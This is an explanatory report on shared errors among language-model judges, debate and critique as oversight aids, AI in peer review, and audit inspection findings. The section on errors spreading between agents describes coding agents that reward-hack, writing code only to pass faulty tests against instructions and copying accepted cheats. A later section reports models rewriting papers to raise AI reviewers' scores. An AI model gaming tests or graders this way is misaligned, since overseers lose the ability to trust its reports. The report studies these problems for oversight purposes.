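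All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. A more accurate model might both resemble a good judge and deserve better marks, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges, and it tended to be weaker for the larger ones. This does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its ability.

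Kim's team used a judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 four-option questions and a weaker model is right on 60. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 48 questions and they would give the same wrong answer on about 3. The weaker model would score 51, nine points too low. If instead both are wrong on 18 questions and give the same wrong answer on 11 of them, both are right on 58, and the weaker model scores 69, nine points too high. Kim's team found this second pattern in real models, where judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and marked down more accurate models.

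An audit firm choosing software could easily overrate a cheap model by counting how often the model's findings match those of an expensive one. This test credits the cheap model whenever both make the same error.

Models also tend to favour their own work when they act as judges, according to two earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite. This bias matters more because the work is not always good. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests in which the research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and holds the results to the same standards as staff work. In a later round, none of six models met those standards, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A firm should therefore not ask a model to choose between a working paper it drafted and one an auditor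 drafted.

A model checking a working paper can look at the evidence, which the judge in Goel's test could not do. If it has the tickets, it can correct a wrong closing time even if it would have made the same error itself. But it has no evidence to check about the contractors, because the file does not mention them.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A larger panel might dilute the errors of any one judge. The nine judges in Kohli's panel came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

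The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of reviewers gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), so nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent). If their errors had been independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or one in eleven.

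The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated and the panel's value fell to 1.94 votes.

People disagree about many of these items, which can make models' errors look more alike than they are. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine models that choose the second are all counted as wrong, though many people chose the same label. On the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, Kohli found that the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.30. Disputed labels therefore seem to account for some of the correlation, but not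 most of it. On a different task with less debatable answers, in which the judges chose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

For comparison, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The estimate treats people as interchangeable, drawing ten labels at random for each item rather than following the same ten people through the test. A panel of colleagues who trained at the same firm might be worth fewer votes.

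*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study at Amazon, used a task closer to auditing. Language-model judges read a product description and decided whether it supported a stated fact, contradicted it or did neither. The 21 judges were seven models from seven companies, each run with three different prompts.

| | Kohli | Scarinci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Does one sentence follow from another? | Does a description support a stated fact? |
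| Judges | 9 models | 7 models with 3 prompts each |
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 92.1% |

Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Each family had only one model, so the within-family figure is the correlation between different prompts for the same model. Using models from different companies lowered the correlation but did not eliminate it. Panels of three judges averaged 91.8 per cent accuracy with three models and one prompt each, and 89.9 per cent with one model and three prompts.

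Whether two models came from the same company mattered less in Kohli's panel. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. A firm cannot tell how different two models' errors will be by knowing which companies made them.

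The panel of 21 beat every one of its members, so correlated judges can still be worth combining. But its three-point lead over the best single judge is somewhat uncertain. The researchers accepted their planted label without a human check whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened on 89 per cent of the items. This scored the panel as correct on all of those items and any judge that disagreed with it as wrong. Based on an expert's check of 400 of these items, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2 per cent of all the final labels are still wrong. Counting the panel as wrong on those would lower its accuracy to about 93 per cent, and the best single judge would match that only if it had been right on roughly three quarters of them.

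The expert found no errors in 100 items on which all the judges had agreed with the planted label. Unanimous judgments were much more reliable here than in Kohli's test, perhaps because a product description usually settles the question.

Of the panel's 630 errors, 235 consisted of accepting a fact that the description did not support, and these would worry an auditor more than the averages do. For example, one description of a wall clock did not mention an alarm, and the majority accepted the statement that the clock had none, when the right answer was that this could not be determined from the description. A panel that reasoned this way about the payroll file would conclude from a list without contractors that no contractors had left.

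### Judges of a different kind

Even if ordinary language models share errors, a judge with a different design might not make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used about 5,000 judgements of essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated.

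The researchers picked the 84 errors that a decision model called Jev was most confident about. On these, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent if their errors had been independent. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. The Decider is a modified version of a Qwen language model, so it may not be as different from language models as its output suggests. Jev's maker has not disclosed what it trained Jev on.

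The number for Jev probably overstates the problem. Several people had rated the texts behind 72 of the confident errors, and they disagreed with each other on 62 of them. Human raters may also follow conventions that nobody told the models about. In one collection of learners' essays, 36 per cent of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4 per cent of the ratings from Jev or any of the three language models. The human raters had the benchmark's own instructions, while the models had the researchers' version of the criteria. If that version left something out, the models could appear to share an error because they were all following the same incomplete instructions.

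In a practical test, Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models, this improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the correct answers. It often saved money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as the decision model.

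One could also read a model's internal state instead of its answer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers inside a model as it processes the claim. Two models might write the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, and probes could tell them apart. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried probes on 15 models whose internals are open to inspection.

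The researchers measured how often two models both accept a false claim, using written answers and probes. After they adjusted the answers so that both methods gave "true" equally often, the rate was 13.3 per cent for written answers and 9.1 per cent for probes. The joint-miss formula splits each figure into the overlap expected from independent errors and the extra overlap from correlation.

| | Both accept a false claim | Expected if independent | Added by correlation |
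|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from better accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). The probes also had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and gave the models none.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. An accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a dissimilar one, at least when the difference in correlation is this small.

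Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that an audit firm could use without an answer key. The firm would ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the company closed every leaver's account within 24 hours" and "at least one leaver's account stayed open for longer". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On the three datasets where shared errors were common, the check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the errors that the models shared in their written answers. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. It would probably also miss an error caused by the missing contractors, because everything in the file supports the false statement.

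### Errors that spread from agent to agent

The models in these studies worked separately, so their shared errors came from their training or from the task. Agents that work together can also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Writing code just to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, and their instructions forbade it.

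When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could read a shared record of teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated if the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent cheated if it contained only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34 per cent) still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. The agent may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the same code spread more when the record marked it accepted. A cheat also shows the agent how to pass a test that honest code fails, even if someone has rejected the cheat.

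Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest planted agents in these networks posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well when a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. After a warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

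Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so a firm should not assume that one maker's models are immune.

All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, audit agents meet similar situations. In the tests by Huang's team, some agents wrote up a procedure they had not carried out. If a partner signed such a paper, next year's agents might find it in the file as an accepted example. Vaid's results suggest that a firm should remove a bad paper from the shared folder, because marking it as rejected may not be enough, and that it should start a new conversation for each task. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they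 continued in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, close to the 32 per cent among agents that had started with an empty record.

### From benchmark questions to audit files

An audit firm cannot assume that a correlation of 0.39 from these studies holds for its own files. Auditors disagree about some findings, much as Kohli's labellers did. One may accept a screenshot as evidence that an account is closed, while another may insist on a query. If the answer key follows the second auditor, every model that accepts the screenshot will seem to share an error. A firm can avoid this problem by seeding files with defects that nobody could dispute, such as a ticket showing that an account was closed nine days late.

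Benchmark tasks also differ from audits. A benchmark item is short, contains what the model needs and offers a few fixed answers. An audit file may run to hundreds of documents, and a model can miss a defect by skipping the page it is on. If two models skipped pages at random, they would skip different ones, and their errors would be less correlated than on a benchmark. But if both relied on the same incomplete personnel list, they would make the same error almost every time. The correlation on real files could therefore be higher or lower than on benchmarks, and it will probably be highest for errors caused by information missing from the file.

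The correlation between the model's errors and the auditor's matters most, because a person still signs the opinion. If it is low, a model can add a great deal even when it shares most of its errors with other models. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda's team, the correlation between physicians' first answers and the model's was about 0.15, well below the typical figure for two models. If an auditor misses 30 defects in 100 and a model misses 20, both would miss about 9 of the same defects at a correlation of 0.15, and about 13 at 0.39. One set of medical questions is limited evidence, but it suggests that a person and a model may complement each other better than two models do.

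Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest the same. On all seven collections that used graded scales, the automated judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. However, this would also happen if the models were worse at the task than people and made the same mistakes.

The difference between people's mistakes and models' mistakes may also be shrinking. Goel and colleagues cite 2021 research on image recognition in which models trained on more data made more humanlike mistakes.

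*Real-World Summarization* (2025) studied a task closer to document review. Two groups of people and several language models marked errors in the same summaries, and the researchers scored how much the marked passages overlapped, from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.34 between the two groups of people and 0.16 between one of those groups and Google's Gemma 3. Gemma 3 may have found real errors that people overlooked, or it may have marked correct passages as errors, and the overlap score cannot distinguish the two. The score also excludes errors that everyone missed.

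Planted errors can solve that problem, but only if people and models search for the same ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test that plants errors in research manuscripts, such as changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 in one place. The test measures how often models detect these errors and compares the models' overall scores for each manuscript with human reviewers' overall scores. Similar overall scores would not show whether a person and a model had missed the same planted error.

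A firm that tests its auditors and its model on the same seeded defects also needs a fairly large number of defects. With 100, the margin of error on the correlation between their errors is about ±0.2, barely small enough to distinguish 0.15 from 0.39. With 400, it is about ±0.1.

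## Experiments in which models help people check other work

A model that makes different errors from an auditor can help her only if she can tell its good objections from its bad ones. AI researchers study this problem as part of scalable oversight, which covers methods intended to let people supervise work they cannot fully check themselves, often with help from AI. Most of these researchers want to train AI systems whose answers are too hard for human graders to check. An auditor who has to review 240 tickets by a deadline has a similar problem, although mostly because she lacks time.

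The methods assume that checking an argument or a criticism is easier than producing the work. In the payroll file, this is true of some objections. Finding a late closure may require opening all 240 tickets, but if a model reports that ticket 117 shows a closure nine days late, the auditor can check this by opening that ticket. The assumption fails when the model reports no late closures, because the auditor would have to repeat the search to confirm it.

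### Three methods applied to one claim

Take the claim that the company closed every leaver's account within 24 hours.

With model-written critique, the auditor gives a model the claim and the file and asks for specific reasons to doubt the claim, each with the page that supports it. She then reads each page and accepts or rejects the objection. She can rule out an invented objection in a few minutes, but checking the cited pages doesn't show her which objections the model missed.

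In a debate, two copies of a model take opposite sides. They write opening statements at the same time, read each other's, and reply for a fixed number of rounds before the auditor decides who is right. Suppose the copy attacking the claim cites ticket 117. The defender replies that the administrator disabled the account on time and only filed the ticket late. The attacker then points to a log entry showing that somebody signed in to the account three days later. The auditor now has to check only the log. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. One known weakness is the obfuscated argument, which is persuasive but too complicated for the auditor to evaluate.

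Decomposition splits the claim into parts that someone can check separately:

- The personnel list names everyone who left during the year.
- Everyone on the list has a ticket.
- Every ticket shows a closing time within 24 hours of the person's last day.
- The closing times on the tickets match the account directory.

A model can check the two middle parts from the file. The other two need records that the company did not supply. Decomposition therefore doesn't find the contractors, but it does leave a line that somebody has to mark as unchecked, as long as whoever wrote the list thought to include it.

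### The first critics and debaters

In 2024 OpenAI trained models to criticise computer code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than unaided people and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. They also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with a critic reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic alone, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the pair did not outperform the critic overall.

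Debate had mixed results in the same year. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, and debate helped them more than a single adviser did. Kenton and colleagues used models as judges on a wider range of tasks and found smaller gains. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate loses much of its advantage when the judge can also read the passage, so part of the benefit may come from debaters quoting the relevant lines. Such quoting could still help an auditor who has access to the whole file but has read only a tenth of it, because she doesn't know what the rest contains.

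Beating a single adviser can also be a low bar. In many experiments the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and an audit firm would not buy a model that was wrong that often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges often erred in these sessions because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### One adviser or both sides

Three later studies measured people's accuracy before and after they received help. Two of them also tested models as judges, and the last row of the table gives one example.

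| Study | Judges | How often the adviser was right | One adviser: before → after | Both sides: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | About half the time | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | Three quarters of the time | 55% → 69% | 55% → 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Half the time | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Half the time | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

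Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o acted either as the debaters or as a single adviser, with reference sources to cite, and participants could ask it questions. Their final accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with a single adviser.

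The published counts show how much of that gap comes from making the adviser argue for wrong answers. When the adviser argued for the right answer, judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 per cent. When it argued for the wrong one, accuracy fell from 61 to 37 per cent. At those rates, an adviser that was right about 70 per cent of the time would have matched the debate, and a better one would have beaten it. (People might trust a better adviser more, which would make its remaining errors more harmful.) A firm with an accurate model therefore has little reason to expect debate to raise its average accuracy. The better argument for debate is that it may protect people when the model is wrong.

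*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from a model. They were told that the model was usually right, and it was right on three of the four. After talking to the model, people averaged 71 per cent, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but it did make them more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments also left people's confidence less well matched to their accuracy.

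In 72 of the transcripts, someone reached the right answer although the model had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 20 of these, the model changed its answer. In 40, the person drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. An auditor could do the same by asking about the leavers in several different ways, preferably in new conversations.

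Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used stronger debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5) and scientific topics that few people know about. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate and did not improve after a session with one adviser. That is encouraging, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than guessing. The two groups' final scores were only nine points apart, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

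Combining several people's judgements helped more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time after debate. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Models had mixed results as judges of debates. Rahman and colleagues gave some model judges personas that imitated people with mainstream or sceptical views. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for models without personas. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. In panels of copies of one model, the researchers instructed some copies to hold a true belief and others a false one. When only one copy had the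 right answer, it gave that answer up during discussion 26 per cent of the time, and when only one was wrong, it corrected itself 18 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. A firm that uses several copies of a model as judges should probably count their votes without letting them confer.

### When a single critique is enough

Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem of forced lying. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. As a baseline, the same judge heard only the defence.

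The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, and it did not reject noticeably more correct ones. In an audit, this would mean that fewer unsupported claims get through, without a matching rise in false alarms.

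In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. It seems to matter both that the critic knows more than the judge and that the judge checks what the critic says, but five combinations are too few to establish a rule.

When the researchers removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, the judge did just as well. If this also applies to people, an auditor could skip the debate and ask for one independent critique, which would cost less and take less time to read. However, the answers in this study were easy to verify. A judge can test an objection to a program by running the program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but an auditor has no similar way to test the objection that a sample of 25 leavers is too small.

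### Evidence without the verdict

The best guidance on what to show the person comes from fact-checking. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a model that splits a sentence into separate factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They took the most common verdict as the model's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

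The model was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. People working without it averaged 75.1 per cent individually and reached 80.6 per cent when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the people's vote. Sending just those sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

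The team then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, each with a different group.

- **Search results and quotations only:** People were right on 79.3 per cent of the sentences that the model had judged correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they scored 64.0 per cent against 61.5, a difference that could be chance.
- **Quotations, reasoning and verdict:** People were right on 86 per cent of the sentences that the model had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on the rest.
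- **Two full arguments for opposite verdicts:** This short form of debate neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it.

Only the quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. When several people saw the quotations and then voted on each uncertain sentence, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent accuracy. Seeing the model's verdict made people follow the model more closely whether it was right or wrong, which is another case of automation bias.

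The benefit did not last. The team later returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7 per cent, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were unaided. Auditors are more like the practised group, so the later result is probably the better guide to how a verdict would affect them.

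An audit firm could copy the design by having the model fetch the tickets and directory entries for each leaver, and showing the auditor the model's conclusion only after she has written her own. Copying the division of labour would be riskier. If the model relies on the incomplete personnel list, it will probably reach the same conclusion in all 50 runs, so its confidence will be high and no person will see the case.

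People who know they are checking a model still miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a model judge that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that researchers planted in its output and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of its correct ratings. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives and 40 per cent of the false negatives. Experts often noticed an error but did not revise their own rating. They revised 21 per cent of their ratings where the model was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

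### Peer review as a field test

Scientific peer review is the nearest thing to a large field test of model-assisted auditing. Reviewers examine a document that others wrote, usually without access to the laboratory or the raw data, and an editor or committee relies on their reports. The big AI conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can handle, and they have been willing to run experiments on their own review processes.

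*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The trial assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to receive private comments from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which reviewers could ignore. The system checked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks.

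About 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, but these cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Assignment to the feedback group did not significantly affect average scores or whether the conference accepted a paper.

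The trial shows that reviewers will use a model's comments to write more clearly. It does not show that they found more errors, because the system commented on the review and avoided suggesting new criticisms of the paper. The equivalent in an audit would be a tool that tells the auditor her note on the leavers is too vague, which would improve the note without alerting her to the missing contractors.

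*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It compared reviewers who were banned from using language models with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to evaluate papers. The difference in rules had almost no effect on scores, confidence or final decisions, perhaps partly because many reviewers did not follow the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5 per cent of those allowed limited use admitted to at least one forbidden use. An audit firm that lets staff use models to summarise evidence but not to judge it may also find that some staff break the rule.

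Neither trial counted the flaws that reviewers found, and unaided reviewers may not find many. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study by Brodeur and colleagues in which teams assessed whether social science results could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did no better than people alone, though they did better than teams led by AI. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* describes a more direct trial at another large AI conference. It compares unaided reviewers with reviewers who have open-ended or structured help from a model, and the senior reviewers who assess the results do not know who had help.

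### The case against automated reviews

Baumann, Pei and colleagues argued in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (May 2026) that current AI systems should not write reviews. They set two minimum conditions for automation. The system must preserve the variety of reviewers' opinions, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science.

The researchers tested how varied the reviews were by measuring the similarity of their texts on a scale where identical texts score 1. A detection tool had labelled 21 per cent of 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR in 2026 as fully AI-generated. Reviews of different papers were slightly more alike if AI had written them (0.486 against 0.467). The difference was larger when the researchers generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared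 with 0.81 for the conference's reviews. The AI reviewers also reused questions across papers, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of them.

For the other condition, a model rewrote each of the 60 papers, with no new experiments and no human oversight, and AI reviewers scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. This should worry auditors more than the finding about similarity, because the client writes the audit file. A company could have a model polish its control descriptions until another model rates them highly, while closing accounts no faster than before.

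Baumann and colleagues respond to four objections. The strongest is that human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. In one conference's experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have had a different outcome with different reviewers. Baumann and colleagues answer that people's errors vary and partly cancel, while models share the same errors, and a trick that works on one model works on many. Another objection is that rewriting makes papers clearer. They reply that it can also add interpretations that the results do not support. A third is that models will improve. They reply that future progress does not justify using a system that fails now, and that accountability would still be unsettled. The last is that conferences cannot reliably enforce a ban on AI. They accept this, but say they are asking for tested tools, not a ban.

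Their evidence that models write similar reviews is weaker than their evidence that the reviews can be gamed. Two reviews can use the same stock phrases and still identify different flaws, and experiments that count flaws have found differences. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model caught 71.6 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, while several models together caught 83.3 per cent. People and models also differed in focus, with people making 80 per cent of the broad comments about a paper as a whole, such as its lack of novelty, and models making 62 per cent of the comments about specific claims.

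Sharing one model's critique may narrow people's opinions. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people received the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Results from one paper are very weak evidence, but similar narrowing could happen when an auditor and her engagement quality reviewer both start from one model's summary.

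### Judging a file that may be incomplete

In most of these experiments, a correct answer exists and the judge can choose it, which is an advantage that auditors lack. In the debates, exactly one of two statements was true, whereas an auditor may have to conclude that the file does not contain enough evidence to answer the question. Two debaters who both rely on the personnel list could argue about closing times for three rounds without mentioning contractors. The fact-checkers could search the open web for what a sentence left out, but an auditor would have to ask the company for another record, which she can do only if she realises that she needs it.

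*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it, and gave the papers to nine language model set-ups and two commercial review tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. If their misses had been independent, they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

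In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of the study's advance registration. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. None of the systems flagged the omission, although a careful reviewer would have. Litvak also cites an earlier benchmark, *AbsenceBench*, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document.

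In Litvak's test, a language model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and he checked only some of its decisions by hand. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for every planted error it caught. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. He also had no human reviewers for comparison, and they might have missed the same seven planted errors.

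Still, psychologists know that the deleted statement should be there because it is standard in their field. Auditors have similar expectations, such as the completeness test in AS 1105. Decomposition could turn those expectations into questions that a model must answer for every file, such as who could have had an account but would not appear on the personnel list. GPT-5.5 reviewed each paper for about 30 cents, so a firm could cheaply test whether this works by running the model on files with items removed, both with and without the extra questions.

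## What inspections and investigations of audits have found

Auditors' failures are the baseline for judging a language model, because the model has to improve on the auditors it would help. The largest record of those failures comes from regulators who inspect finished audits. The regulators mostly record work that auditors failed to do, and rarely record problems that auditors missed.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

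Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024 inspectors examined 171 firms and parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). They mostly choose audits that look risky, for example because of a recent merger, and choose the rest mainly at random. The firm has no say in the choice. Within each audit, inspectors look only at selected areas, such as revenue.

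If inspectors suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still suspect it, they send a written comment, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in its report, and in which part. Part I.A covers the most serious deficiencies, in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence. Part I.B covers other breaches of the standards, such as not telling the client's audit committee about a significant risk, and Part I.C covers breaches of independence rules.

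The accounts may be right even when an audit has a Part I.A finding. Firms often do the missing work afterwards, which sometimes confirms the audit opinion and sometimes uncovers a serious error.

The deficiency rate is therefore not the auditor's miss rate in the formula for joint misses. Skipping a test on accurate accounts counts as a deficiency, even though the auditor has missed nothing. Inspectors may also pass an auditor who followed every standard but missed a serious problem because of a convincing forgery.

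The rate also depends on how inspectors choose audits. In 2024 the PCAOB expected about 37 per cent of the audits it had picked for risk to appear in Part I.A, but only 19 per cent of those it had picked at random. The figure for random picks is a better guide to an ordinary audit. In both groups, about three quarters of the audits had at least one deficiency of some kind.

### Deficiency rates since 2020

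The rates rose for several years and then fell sharply. The table combines figures from the PCAOB, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) and *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value.

| Inspection year | All inspected firms, Part I.A | Big Four, Part I.A |
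|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% (later revised to 38%) | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025, down from 60 and 48 per cent. The gap between them and the Big Four is still wide. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found deficiencies in 8 of the 185 Big Four audits in which they looked at revenue, and in 8 of 42 at BDO and Grant Thornton. A model could therefore help much more at some firms than at others.

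Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent. The sample was small, with 103 audits by 61 audit firms, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). The 66 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 23 per cent for listed companies, because brokerage audits belong to a separate inspection programme that doesn't use the Part I.A category.

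### Whether the fall is real

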